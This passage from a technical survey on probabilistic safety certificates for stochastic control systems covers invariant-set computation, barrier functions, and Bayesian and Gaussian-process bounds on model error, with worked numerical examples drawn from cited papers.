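In the running example with a = 1 and no limit on the input, one can solve the recursion by hand. The best input is always u = −x, which cancels the old state and leaves only the latest push. The chance of staying within |x| ≤ h for N steps is therefore pᴺ, where p is the chance that a single push is no larger than h in size. For a 99% chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps, h has to be about 0.44.

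### Why one pass is not enough

To find an invariant set inside the allowed set X, the algorithm starts with S = X, computes V(0, x) for every state x in S, and removes the states where this value is below p. From each remaining state, the system can stay in X with probability at least p. But some of the paths that stay in X may pass through removed states, so the probability of staying in the smaller set may be below p.

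A small example is a system with two allowed states, A and B, one step to survive, and a level of 90%. From A, the system stays at A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it leaves the allowed set with probability 20%. In the first pass, the survival probability is 100% from A and 80% from B, so the algorithm removes B. In the second pass, moving to B counts as leaving, so the survival probability from A falls to 50%. The algorithm removes A as well, and no invariant set exists at this level.

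It therefore repeats the calculation on each smaller set until a pass removes nothing. With finitely many states, this takes at most as many passes as there are states, since every pass but the last removes at least one state. The result is the largest N-step set at level p inside X. A largest set exists because the union of two such sets is also such a set. Each starting state can keep its old policy, which is at least as likely to keep the state in the union as in the original set. The intersection of two such sets may not be one, because the policy that keeps the state in one set may drive it out of the other.

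Gao and his co-authors carry out each pass as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

minimise Σ v(k, x) over all steps k and states x

subject to v(k, x) ≥ Σ T(y | x, u)·v(k+1, y) for every input u, and v(N, x) ≥ 1

The constraints force v(k, x) to be at least the survival probability under each input, and the minimisation lowers it to the largest of these probabilities, which is V(k, x). For |S| states and |U| inputs, the program has |S|·(N+1) variables and |S|·(N·|U|+1) constraints. The paper's estimate of the total running time, proportional to |S|²·(N·|U|+1), looks too low because it relies on a theorem about linear programs with a fixed number of variables, and here that number grows with |S|.

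### Runs without an end

For an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from. The best probability G(x) of staying in S forever satisfies

G(x) = max over u of Σ T(y | x, u)·G(y), summed over y in S

but so does the function that is zero everywhere, and a program that minimises would return zero. The correct answer is the largest solution. Gao and colleagues find it with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only the values 0 and 1:

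maximise Σ g(x) over all states x, with 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ 1

subject to g(x) ≥ Σ T(y | x, u)·g(y) for every u

g(x) ≤ Σ T(y | x, u)·g(y) + (1 − κ(x, u))·Δ for every u

Σ κ(x, u) ≥ 1, summed over u, with each κ(x, u) equal to 0 or 1

The constant Δ is larger than 1, so the third line has no effect when κ(x, u) is 0. When κ(x, u) is 1, the two inequalities together make g(x) equal to the survival probability under input u. The last line requires this equality for at least one input, which the policy then chooses at x. The program has |S|·|U| binary variables, and such problems are NP-hard in general, so the time to solve them can grow exponentially with their size.

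A set S with a positive infinite-horizon level must contain a robust invariant core, a subset in which some input keeps the state with probability one. To see why, take the states where G reaches its maximum. G(x) is the average of G over the next states, counting those outside S as zero. This average can equal the maximum only if the next state also has the maximum value with probability one. The system can therefore stay among these states with probability one, so their value is 1.

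From states in S outside the core, the system has to reach the core before it leaves S. The 2021 journal version shows that S is an infinite-horizon set with level p if, from every such state, the optimal inputs bring the system into the core within two steps with probability at least p. The matching necessary condition allows this probability to fall short of p by up to ρ²/(1−ρ), where ρ is the largest probability that the system is still in S but outside the core after one step. For ρ = 0.1 the difference is about one percentage point, but above ρ = 0.62 the necessary condition is always met and so cannot exclude any set.

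When the system is finite, the core also makes the binary variables unnecessary, because the probability of staying in S forever equals the probability of reaching the core before leaving S. One can find the core by repeatedly removing from S the states where no input is certain to keep the system in the remaining set, then set g = 1 on the core and solve an ordinary linear program for the other states.

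With Gaussian noise, no bounded set has a robust invariant core, so none has a positive infinite-horizon level. Tkachev and Abate, in *Stability and attractivity of absorbing sets for discrete-time Markov processes*, state the corresponding result for systems with a fixed policy. If the distribution of the next state changes continuously with the current state, the probability of staying forever in a closed and bounded set is zero from every start, unless the set contains a subset that the state never leaves. In the running example, an error confined to |e| ≤ 0.51 has a 50% chance of leaving that range within about 69,000 steps, or two hours at ten steps a second. A whole-run certificate under Gaussian noise must therefore specify the run's length.

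To compute an infinite-horizon set in a continuous example, Gao and colleagues truncate the Gaussian noise. They first compute the core for disturbances of at most 0.05 in each of two components, then add every state from which a single input brings the system into the core with probability 80%. This requires no iteration, but the result is not, in general, the largest possible set. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/30 before truncation, so the cutoff is at only 1.5 standard deviations. The guarantee doesn't cover the untruncated noise, which would exceed the bound in about one time step in four.

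### Continuous states and the cost of a grid

When the state is continuous, a computer can't store V for every x. The usual remedy is to divide X into cells, let one point represent each cell, and treat the result as a finite system. Gao and colleagues also divide the set of inputs. They prove that the error this causes in V(0, x) is at most

4·vol(X)·L·N·δ

where vol(X) is the length, area or volume of X and δ bounds the diameter of every cell. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the probability density of the next state can change as the current state, the input or the next state varies. The error goes to zero with δ, so the approximation converges. To certify level p for the true system, the designer requires p plus the error bound on the grid. This can't exceed 1, so δ has to be smaller than (1 − p)/(4·vol(X)·L·N). The bound grows with N, which is why the method does not extend to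 infinite horizons.

The bound requires a very fine grid. In the running example, X has length 2 and L is 24. To certify a 99% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps, δ has to be below 0.00000005, which means about 39 million cells for a system with a single state variable. The actual error of a much coarser grid may well be tiny, but the certificate can use only a proven bound on that error.

Gao and colleagues do not meet the condition in their two-dimensional example, a linear system in a square with sides of length 1. They computed a 5-step set at the 80% level, and the algorithm stopped after 8 passes. They ignored the error term because they considered L small. But with a noise standard deviation of 1/30, L is more than 2,600, and the theorem would require over 100 billion cells. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that the computed set is accurate, although it may be.

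The motion-planning example is finite from the start, so it needs no such approximation. A robot occupies one of 16 cells in a four-by-four grid and faces one of four directions, which makes 64 states, and it has four manoeuvres. Driving forward succeeds with probability 80%, and the robot drifts to the left or right with probability 10% each. Turning and then driving succeeds with probability 95%. Some cells contain obstacles, and one is a resting place that the robot never leaves, so this cell can serve as the robust invariant core. The mixed-integer program has at most 64 continuous variables, 256 binary variables and 704 constraints. For a level of 90% over an infinite horizon, the algorithm finished in two passes. The first pass found two states below 90%, which were the same cell with the robot facing east and facing west. From every state in the final set, the robot can avoid the obstacles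 forever with probability at least 90%.

The 2019 Gao preprint also contains a climate-control example, which the journal version drops. The controller must keep a room between 23 and 28 °C for 50 one-minute steps while it is 15 °C outside, with Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 0.5 °C. The computed probability of success was above 98% from every starting temperature in the range, so the whole range is a 50-step probabilistic invariant set at that level. The worst starting temperature is 23 °C, where full heating raises the expected temperature to 24.2 °C in the first minute, only 2.4 standard deviations above the lower limit. In 1,000 simulated runs from 23 °C, the average probability of being too cold was 1.5%, within the allowed 2%.

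Some of those runs became too cold only around minute 30. By then a good policy would hold the room near 25.5 °C, five standard deviations from either limit, so such failures should almost never happen. The policy computed on the grid was therefore probably not close to the best one. The preprint does not give the grid's resolution. The error bound would require at least 240,000 temperature cells for a 98% guarantee.

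Neither version gives run times, but *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) does for a comparable calculation. A robot that can't steer accurately has to reach a corner of a 50-by-50-metre room without hitting a wall. On a laptop, the calculation for 20 time steps took 4 seconds with a grid of 25 by 25 points and 90 seconds with 100 by 100.

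Memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of state variables because the grid needs a cell for every combination of their values. With 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. Storing V for a single time step of a six-variable car model would take about 8 terabytes. Even if computing time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, the 90-second calculation would take about 285 years. The table of transition probabilities grows faster, since it has an entry for every pair of cells under every input. The inputs also need a grid, so each additional input variable multiplies the work.

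### Linear programs over functions

Schmid and Lygeros avoid cells by keeping the state and input continuous in the linear program. The unknown is a function V(k, x), and the constraints must hold at infinitely many points. They prove that, if the maximising inputs exist, this program has the same solution as dynamic programming, except possibly on a set of states that carries no weight in the objective. To solve it numerically, they write V as a weighted sum of a few hundred bell-shaped functions and impose the constraints at randomly sampled states and inputs.

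Their formulation also covers the lowest probability, over all policies, of staying inside the safe set. If this is at least p from a given state, a system starting there stays safe with probability at least p whatever the controller does. A learning controller can therefore experiment freely from such states. They also link invariance to reachability. The highest probability of ever entering a region equals one minus the lowest probability of staying outside it.

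For certification, however, the approximation errs in the wrong direction. Every function that satisfies the constraints of the maximum-invariance program is at least as large as the true V, so the program overestimates the probability of safety if the chosen bell-shaped functions can't reproduce V exactly. Sampling the constraints weakens even the guarantee that the result is no smaller than V, because the solution may violate constraints between the samples. In the robot example, which combines safety with reaching a target, the bell-shaped functions tended to give higher probabilities than the grid. They were also slower in the larger case, taking 5,355 seconds with 20 by 20 functions compared with 27 seconds with 5 by 5. Schmid and Lygeros acknowledge that their linear programs are no more efficient than ordinary dynamic programming, and present them mainly as a new perspective on the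 problem.

### Bounding the risk with a supermartingale

A barrier function gives a bound on the safe side without computing V. It is a function B of the state that is non-negative everywhere, at least 1 on the unsafe set, and at most η at the start. From every safe state it may grow by at most c per step on average:

E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ B(x) + c

It then follows that

Pr(the state is unsafe at some step up to N) ≤ η + c·N

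The proof uses the quantity B(x(k)) + c·(N − k), followed until the state first becomes unsafe. It is a supermartingale, meaning it never rises on average. It starts at no more than η + c·N and reaches at least 1 if the state becomes unsafe. Doob's inequality, which Tkachev and Abate also use, bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale reaches 1 by its starting value. With c = 0 the bound covers an infinite run, but it cannot be informative there under Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, because the state is certain to leave the safe set eventually.

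How good the bound is depends on the choice of B. In the running example with a = 1, e(0) = 0 and the unsafe set |e| > h, the function B(e) = e²/h² uses only the variance of the noise. It gives c = 0.01/h², so 99% safety over 1,000 steps requires h = 31.6, hardly better than the Chebyshev margin. The function B(e) = exp(30·(e² − h²)) uses the Gaussian tail. It starts at exp(−30·h²) and grows by at most 0.58 times that value per step, so h only has to be 0.61. This is somewhat looser than the 0.51 from the union bound, but the barrier also works for nonlinear systems, for which the distribution of the state after 500 steps has no simple formula.

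The designer must check the barrier conditions at every state, but only for one step. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) describes this as a major benefit because the designer can draw a conclusion about the whole run without simulating the system over time. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) applies the same idea in continuous time and uses the bound to design a feedback controller that keeps the system's probability of leaving the safe region below a chosen value. Designers can also check barrier conditions on models sampled from a posterior, as a later section discusses.

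*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that barrier functions and grids approximate the same dynamic program. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves the barrier bound by showing that, at each stage of dynamic programming, the barrier lies above the true probability of becoming unsafe. A grid can come as close to the best possible certificate as the designer likes, but getting closer takes more computation. Barrier functions carry no such guarantee, so a high bound may mean either that the system is risky or that the search found a poor B.

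### Making the safety probability itself invariant

Dynamic programming is too slow to run while a car is moving, and a rule that looks only one step ahead can let small risks accumulate. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) combines a long-run calculation made in advance with a short-sighted rule applied during operation. Let F(x) be the probability that the system, starting from state x, stays safe for the next H units of time. The method requires F(x) to stay above a threshold p, rather than requiring the state to stay in a set.

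They work in continuous time with noise that acts at every instant. For each input u, the function D(x, u) gives the expected rate of change of F. The controller may use only inputs that satisfy

D(x, u) ≥ −α·(F(x) − p)

with a positive constant α in the simplest case. If α is 1 and p is 0.9, a state with F = 0.95 allows F to fall at an average rate of at most 0.05 per unit of time. At F = 0.9 it may not fall on average, and at F = 0.85 it has to rise. For systems in which the input enters linearly, the condition is also linear in u, so a safety filter can impose it on a neural network's inputs by solving a small optimisation problem.

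By the theorem, if F starts above p and the controller always satisfies the condition, the expected value of F stays at or above p. The proof averages the condition over all possible states. Whenever the expected value of F equals p, its rate of change is at least zero, so it can't fall below p.

In a one-dimensional simulation with H = 10 and p = 0.9, Wang and colleagues applied the riskiest inputs that each method permits. Their rule kept the expected safety probability near 0.9. Three existing rules, which constrain the state over the next instant or time step, did not keep it high with comparable settings. In a second system, the controller loses all influence once the state falls to 1.5, although the state remains safe down to 1. The three existing rules let the state drift into this region, and their expected safety probability fell to zero. The new rule kept it near 0.8, which is still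 below 0.9, presumably because no input can satisfy the condition in that region, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

The method assumes that the designer knows the dynamics and the noise, that the controller measures the state accurately, that F is smooth, and that a permitted input always exists. It still requires heavy computation, now to find F. Computing F for the best possible policy is again a dynamic programming problem. For a fixed controller, F can be estimated by simulation, and the experiments used 10,000 simulated paths for each estimate. This gives a standard error of 0.003 at F = 0.9, but the rule also uses the derivatives of F, which are harder to estimate.

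The guarantee covers each window of length H separately. At any time t, the probability of staying safe from t to t + H is at least p, averaged over the states the system might be in at t. If each window has a 10% risk, the union bound implies that a run of ten consecutive windows could have a failure probability of up to 100%. To cover a whole run, the designer has to make H as long as the run or divide the permitted risk among the windows, as the union bound does among steps.

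## How does Bayesian inference turn data into a bound on model error?

The last two sections assumed a known model. A designer who learns the model from data also needs a model error set. To get it, the designer finds a credible set of models and then the largest prediction error that any of them implies.

Wabersich and colleagues do this for linear systems with n state components and m inputs. Let z = (x, u) be the state and the input stacked into one vector. The model is

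x(k+1) = θ′·z(k) + w(k)

Column θᵢ of the unknown matrix θ holds the n + m coefficients that determine the next value of state component i. The noise is Gaussian and independent across components, and the designer knows its standard deviation σ.

### From prior to posterior

The prior for θᵢ is a Gaussian with mean mᵢ and covariance Sᵢ. Suppose the data consist of N steps, where step j started from zⱼ and component i then took the value yⱼ. Under a candidate θᵢ, that value has a probability density proportional to exp(−(yⱼ − θᵢ′·zⱼ)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying the prior by this factor for every step gives a posterior proportional to

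exp(−½·[Σ (yⱼ − θᵢ′·zⱼ)²/σ² + (θᵢ − mᵢ)′·Sᵢ⁻¹·(θᵢ − mᵢ)])

The exponent is quadratic in θᵢ, so the posterior is again Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic and linear terms gives

Cᵢ = Σ zⱼ·zⱼ′/σ² + Sᵢ⁻¹

μᵢ = Cᵢ⁻¹·(Σ zⱼ·yⱼ/σ² + Sᵢ⁻¹·mᵢ)

The posterior has mean μᵢ and covariance Cᵢ⁻¹, where Cᵢ is the precision matrix. Every observation adds to Cᵢ. The nominal model uses the posterior means as its coefficients, so it predicts μ′·z.

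In the running example, a is the only unknown, and y is x(k+1) − u(k). A prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has precision 4. The single measurement from the first section, 0.56 at x = 0.5, adds a precision of 0.25/0.01 = 25. The posterior mean is (4·1 + 25·1.12)/29 = 1.10, and the standard deviation is 1/√29 = 0.19. After 100 samples with a mean square state of 0.25, the data contribute a precision of 2,500, so the prior hardly matters and the standard deviation falls to 0.02.

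*Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning* (Umenberger, Schön and colleagues, 2019) shows that with a flat prior, the posterior mean is the ordinary least-squares estimate. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it is the regularised least-squares estimate, which penalises large coefficients. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) uses such a prior. Wabersich and colleagues also centre their prior on zero, but with a variance of 10 in the car simulation, it pulls the estimates towards zero only slightly.

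The samples may come from one continuous run, even though each state then depends on the one before, because the likelihood is a product of one-step probabilities. The way the controller chose its inputs cancels out as long as it used only past data. Umenberger and colleagues point out that some earlier bounds needed independent samples, so a designer would have to discard most of a run. This matters for a learning controller, whose data come from such runs.

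The formulas require a known noise covariance. If the designer has to infer it as well, the posterior is generally no longer Gaussian. In that case, *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* (2018) draws random samples from the posterior and discards the least probable ones.

### The credible ellipsoid

There are d = n·(n + m) coefficients in total. Stack them into one vector, also written θ, with mean μ and a precision matrix C that has the blocks C₁, …, Cₙ on its diagonal. Under the posterior, (θ − μ)′·C·(θ − μ) is a sum of d squared independent standard Gaussian variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution. The credible set is the ellipsoid

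{θ : (θ − μ)′·C·(θ − μ) ≤ r}

where r is the chi-squared quantile with d degrees of freedom for the required probability. For a alone at 98%, r is 5.41, and the half-width is √5.41 × 0.02 = 0.047. If the estimate is 1, the credible interval runs from 0.953 to 1.047.

The preprint by Wabersich and colleagues has misprints here too. It centres the ellipsoid on zero instead of μ, and it calls the precision matrix C the posterior covariance. In the running example, centring the interval on zero would give |a| ≤ 0.047, which excludes the estimate. Treating the precision of 2,500 as a variance would give a half-width of 116.

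*Gaussian inference for data-driven state-feedback design of nonlinear systems* (2022) gives both a Bayesian and a frequentist interpretation of the ellipsoid. In the frequentist interpretation, the data are random, so the probability is how often the procedure produces a region that contains the true coefficients.

### What the data must contain

Data narrow the ellipsoid only in directions of z that the system has explored. The data alone can determine every coefficient only if the matrix Σ zⱼ·zⱼ′ is invertible, in which case control theorists call the data persistently exciting. A Gaussian prior makes C invertible even when this matrix is not, but the ellipsoid stays as wide as the prior made it in any unexplored direction.

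Ordinary feedback can leave some combinations of parameters undetermined, however long the system runs. Suppose the effect of the input is also unknown, so that the running example becomes x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), and the controller always applies u = −0.5·x. The data then depend on a and b only through a − 0.5·b. This equals 0.5 for both a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.5, b = 2, so no number of samples can distinguish the two pairs.

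Umenberger and colleagues therefore add a random excitation to the feedback. If the excitation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise, 100 samples reduce the standard deviation of b to 0.1 and that of a to 0.08. The uncertainty about a is still four times as large as in the original example, partly because the state barely moves.

The size of the excitation affects how many samples the designer needs, even when b is known. Under feedback alone, the mean square state in the running example is 0.0133, and reaching a standard deviation of 0.02 would take about 1,900 samples, or three minutes at ten steps a second. With a mean square state of 0.25, it would take ten seconds.

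How the designer reaches 0.25 affects safety. Random Gaussian inputs that produce it give the state a standard deviation of 0.5, so the state would violate the limit |x| ≤ 1 in about 5% of steps. A plan that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 provides slightly more information and, if a is close to 1, keeps the state more than four standard deviations from the limit.

Excitation that yields less information can still lead to better control. Umenberger and colleagues simulated a system with three state components and two inputs to compare two ways of choosing excitation. Their method chooses it for its expected effect on future control costs, while the alternative excites the system as much as a cost limit allows. Their method gathered less information overall but achieved lower costs, because it reduced the uncertainty that mattered most for control. A safety certificate depends on the largest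 prediction error, so the designer should excite the directions that contribute most to that error.

### The largest prediction error

For a model θ in the ellipsoid, component i of the prediction error is (θᵢ − μᵢ)′·z. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

((θᵢ − μᵢ)′·z)² ≤ (θᵢ − μᵢ)′·Cᵢ·(θᵢ − μᵢ) × z′·Cᵢ⁻¹·z

The last factor is the posterior variance of the prediction for component i at z. Let s(z) be the largest of the n standard deviations. Adding the inequalities for all components gives

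‖(θ − μ)′·z‖ ≤ √r·s(z)

where θ and μ are again matrices. This holds for every z at once whenever the true model lies in the ellipsoid. It is also the best possible bound for the ellipsoid, since a model that puts its whole deviation into the least certain component reaches it. Umenberger and colleagues' credible region, which they formulate as a matrix inequality to suit robust control, leads to the same bound. Their region is somewhat larger than the ellipsoid, but the largest error at any given z is the same.

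The model error set is the ball of radius

w_max = √r × the largest value of s(z)

In the running example, s(z) is 0.02·|x|. If the state stays within |x| ≤ 2, w_max is √5.41 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.093. This single radius is conservative near zero, because the error is at most 0.023 for |x| ≤ 0.5.

The factor √r grows with the number of coefficients. The car has six state components and two inputs, which gives 48 coefficients, and at 98% √r is 8.4. A designer can reduce this factor by bounding each component separately and giving each bound a share of the 2% risk. Each component depends on only eight coefficients, so the factor falls to 4.8. The model error set is then a box, whose corners extend beyond the ball if all components are equally uncertain.

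### Why the region must be bounded

A linear model with any error in its coefficients has an unbounded prediction error, because the error grows in proportion to z. But the definition of Wabersich and colleagues requires the model error to stay in the set for every possible state and input. They therefore compute the bound inside a larger region that contains the allowed states and inputs with a margin, and assume that the same bound holds outside that region.

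The data do not support this assumption. If the real system is exactly linear, the assumption is false unless the estimate is perfect. It is more plausible for a machine whose response levels off at extreme states. The assumption matters little in the running example, because a state planned at the limit x = 1 would have to deviate by 8.7 standard deviations of the error to leave |x| ≤ 2.

A larger outer region increases w_max. Shrinking the region to |x| ≤ 1.5 would reduce w_max from 0.093 to 0.070, but a state planned at the limit would then leave the region if it strayed by only 4.3 standard deviations. A stricter certificate could avoid the assumption by counting every departure from the outer region as a failure.

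### The polytope shortcut

Wabersich and colleagues do not use the Cauchy-Schwarz bound. They replace the ellipsoid with a polytope and check only its corners, which is enough because the size of the prediction error is a convex function of the coefficients. The construction starts with the ends of the ellipsoid's axes,

μ ± √(r/λⱼ)·vⱼ

where λⱼ and vⱼ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of C. The polytope with these 2d corners lies inside the ellipsoid, so the designer has to stretch it until it contains the ellipsoid.

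The required factor is √d. Rescaling the coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1 and the polytope into the set of points t with |t₁| + … + |t_d| ≤ 1. On the ball this sum can be as large as √d, which happens when all coordinates are equal in size. For the car's 48 coefficients, each axis has to be √48, or about 6.9, times as long.

The polytope's w_max is between 2.4 and 6.9 times as large as necessary. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound adds the squared contributions of the eight axes that belong to one state component and takes the root, which gives between 1 and √8 times the largest contribution. The polytope bound multiplies the largest contribution by √48. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound needs no more computing time. Its maximum is at a corner of the outer region, which has only 256 corners because it is defined by upper and lower limits on eight variables.

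The difference is smaller when the model has few coefficients. In the version of the running example with unknown a and b, the 100 weakly excited samples give a direct bound of 0.66 and a polytope bound of 0.90 over the outer region |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 1. Neither would leave much room within a limit of 1, so the designer would need better data with either bound.

The preprint uses the factor √d in its derivation but √2 in its final formula, and √2 is correct only for two coefficients. With 48 coefficients, the polytope would not contain the ellipsoid, and the proof would fail. The preprint also lists only one end of each axis. The polytope needs both, although opposite ends give the same w_max.

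### Unknown nonlinear functions

Linear regression assumes that the designer knows the form of the dynamics and lacks only the coefficients; a later section discusses what happens when the assumed form is wrong. A Gaussian process is a more flexible model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. Any finite set of function values has a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel k(z, z̃) gives the covariance between the values at z and z̃. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

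k(z, z̃) = α²·exp(−Σ (zⱼ − z̃ⱼ)²/(2·lⱼ²))

The amplitude α describes the typical size of the function's values, and the length scale lⱼ describes how far one must move along coordinate j before the function changes substantially. Designers usually fit a separate process to each state component.

Given N noisy measurements y, the posterior mean and variance at z are

μ(z) = k(z)′·(K + σ²·I)⁻¹·y

s(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z)′·(K + σ²·I)⁻¹·k(z)

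where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points and the vector k(z) those between z and each data point. With the kernel k(z, z̃) = z′·S·z̃, these formulas reproduce linear regression with prior covariance S and mean zero.

With the squared-exponential kernel, the uncertainty depends on the distance to the data. For an amplitude and length scale of 1, noise of 0.1 and a single measurement, the posterior standard deviation is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.80 one length scale away, and almost 1, the prior value, three length scales away. A linear model can extrapolate from a few well-chosen samples, but a Gaussian process with this kernel needs data throughout the region. If the length scale is a quarter of the range of each of the car's eight variables, placing one sample in each cell one length scale wide takes 4⁸, or about 65,000, samples.

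The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of samples. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time by approximating the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine functions. This turns the problem back into Bayesian linear regression, with these functions in place of z. The paper's error bound includes extra terms for the part of the unknown function that the chosen frequencies can't represent.

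The amplitude and length scales must also be chosen. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the typical procedure, which is to choose the values that make the data most probable and hold them fixed when computing the error bound. The bound then leaves out any uncertainty about these values, which *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) accounts for by computing a confidence region for them.

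### A band at one point and a band over a region

At any single point, the posterior of a Gaussian process is an ordinary Gaussian, so the true value lies within 2.33·s(z) of the mean with probability 98%. A model error set needs more than this. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, contrast two statements, where η(z) is the half-width of the band:

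for every z: Pr(|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ η(z)) ≥ 1 − δ

Pr(|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ η(z) for every z) ≥ 1 − δ

A band can contain the unknown function with 98% probability at each point, yet the function may still leave the band somewhere with probability close to 1. Safety at each step differs from safety throughout a run in the same way. A robust invariant set requires the error bound to hold at every state the system reaches, and those states depend on the unknown function itself. The certificate therefore needs a band that contains the function at all points at once with high probability.

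For linear regression, the ellipsoid already gives a bound that holds at every x at once. In the running example the factor stays at 2.33, because the error is (a − μ)·x, and a bound that holds at one non-zero x holds at all of them. With eight coefficients, the factor for a single state component rises to 4.3. A Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel corresponds to regression with infinitely many coefficients, so the chi-squared factor would be infinite.

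Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, solve this with a grid. They assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Let M be the number of grid points needed to bring every point of the region within a distance τ of one of them. With

β = 2·ln(M/δ)

the error at any one grid point exceeds √β·s(z) with probability at most δ/M, so by the union bound it exceeds this at any of them with probability at most δ. Between grid points, the function, the posterior mean and s(z) can change only by a limited amount, which Lederer and colleagues bound by a constant γ. The final band, √β·s(z) + γ, holds over the whole region with probability at least 1 − δ.

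The grid has to be extremely fine. For a function on |x| ≤ 2 with an amplitude and length scale of 1, noise of 0.1 and 100 samples, τ = 0.001 gives √β = 4.9, but γ is more than 17, which makes the bound useless. With τ = 10⁻¹⁰, γ falls to 0.008, while √β rises only to 7.5. This grid has 40 billion points, but it exists only in the proof.

The logarithm in β comes from the Gaussian tail. Teutsch and colleagues use a similar grid argument for other kinds of noise. For 2,000 grid points and δ = 2%, their noise term is multiplied by 5.1 if the noise is sub-Gaussian and by 447 if the designer knows only its variance. The same weakness made the Chebyshev margin useless for long runs.

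Many control papers instead treat the unknown function g as fixed and assume a bound B on its norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel. The norm measures how complex the function is by the kernel's standards. The band is then β·s(z), where β is now the factor itself. In the form that Jagdt and colleagues give for a full Gaussian process,

β = B + (R/σ)·√(2·ln(√det(I + K/σ²)/δ))

Here R² is the variance proxy of the noise. In the running example, g(x) = (a − 1)·x, and we assume |a − 1| ≤ 0.5. We use the linear kernel 0.25·x·x̃, which matches the prior standard deviation of 0.5. Then B is 1, the determinant is 626, and β is 4.8 at 98%. The model error bound for |x| ≤ 2 becomes 0.19, about twice the Bayesian bound of 0.093.

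In return, the guarantee holds for every a that satisfies the assumption, and the 98% probability is over the noise, not over a prior. The guarantee also holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a controller can update its model as it learns without splitting the 2% failure probability among the updates.

The weak point is B, because few engineers could name a plausible limit for the norm of an unknown nonlinear function, though they can for a single coefficient. Lederer and colleagues object to this and to how restrictive the function space is. For the squared-exponential kernel, it contains only analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their own power series. Lederer and colleagues' own assumption is not easy to check either, since it requires the real system to be a typical draw from the chosen process.

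Some safety filters bound the model error only at individual points. *ProBF* (Kumar, Liu et al., 2021) fits a Gaussian process to the error in a barrier function's rate of change and requires the barrier condition to hold with high probability at the current state. In simulations of a Segway and a quadrotor, this led to significantly fewer safety violations than a neural network that gave no uncertainty estimate. *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou et al., 2023) also assumes an error bound that holds with a given probability for each state and input separately. Such a bound can justify the next input, but it does not establish that a set is invariant.

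In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues require the band to hold jointly at finitely many points per time step, for as long as the system operates. They note that a bound on the function's norm gives a stronger result, covering the whole region of allowed states and inputs.

The designer still has to convert the band over the outer region into a model error set. If the nominal model is linear, its error at z is at most the gap between its prediction and μ(z), plus the half-width of the band at z. The designer has to maximize this sum over the outer region. For a nonlinear function, this is typically a non-convex problem, so checking the corners is no longer enough. Wabersich and colleagues suggest using a computer to evaluate the sum at each point of a grid over states and inputs.

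## How do the two bounds become one safety margin?

The designer now has a covariance for the noise and a model error set for the learned model. For each limit, the controller needs a single number that specifies how far inside the limit the nominal trajectory must stay. Wabersich and colleagues obtain this number by splitting the error into two parts, bounding each part and adding the bounds.

### Splitting the error

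The true state deviates from the nominal trajectory according to

e(k+1) = A·e(k) + m(k) + w(k), with e(0) = 0

where A again combines the dynamics with the feedback and m(k) is the model error at step k. This recursion is linear, so e is the sum of two errors that both start at zero:

e_model(k+1) = A·e_model(k) + m(k)

e_noise(k+1) = A·e_noise(k) + w(k)

The second line describes the error of a system whose model is exact, so the probabilistic reachable set for known noise applies to it unchanged. In the running example, that set has a half-width of 0.269 at the 98% level.

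The model error has no known distribution, so e_model needs a worst-case bound instead. If the true model lies in the credible set, and we again assume that the bound also holds outside the outer region, m(k) always stays in the model error set. The designer can then compute a robust invariant set E that contains zero and accounts for the worst sequence of errors in the model error set.

Wabersich and colleagues attach a probability level p_model to E, the probability that E is invariant under the true model error. E contains e_model at every step of every run if the true model is in the credible set, but otherwise there is no guarantee for any step. By contrast, every run may occasionally leave the noise set.

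### A robust ellipsoid from a matrix inequality

Let the model error set be the ellipsoid m′·Q⁻¹·m ≤ 1. For the ball of radius w_max from the previous section, Q is w_max² times the identity matrix. The designer looks for an ellipsoid

E = {e : e′·P·e ≤ α}

such that A·e + m is in E for every e in E and every m in the model error set. The matrix P fixes the shape of E and α fixes its size.

Suppose two non-negative numbers τ₀ and τ₁, called multipliers, satisfy

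(A·e + m)′·P·(A·e + m) ≤ τ₀·e′·P·e + τ₁·m′·Q⁻¹·m for all e and m

τ₀·α + τ₁ ≤ α

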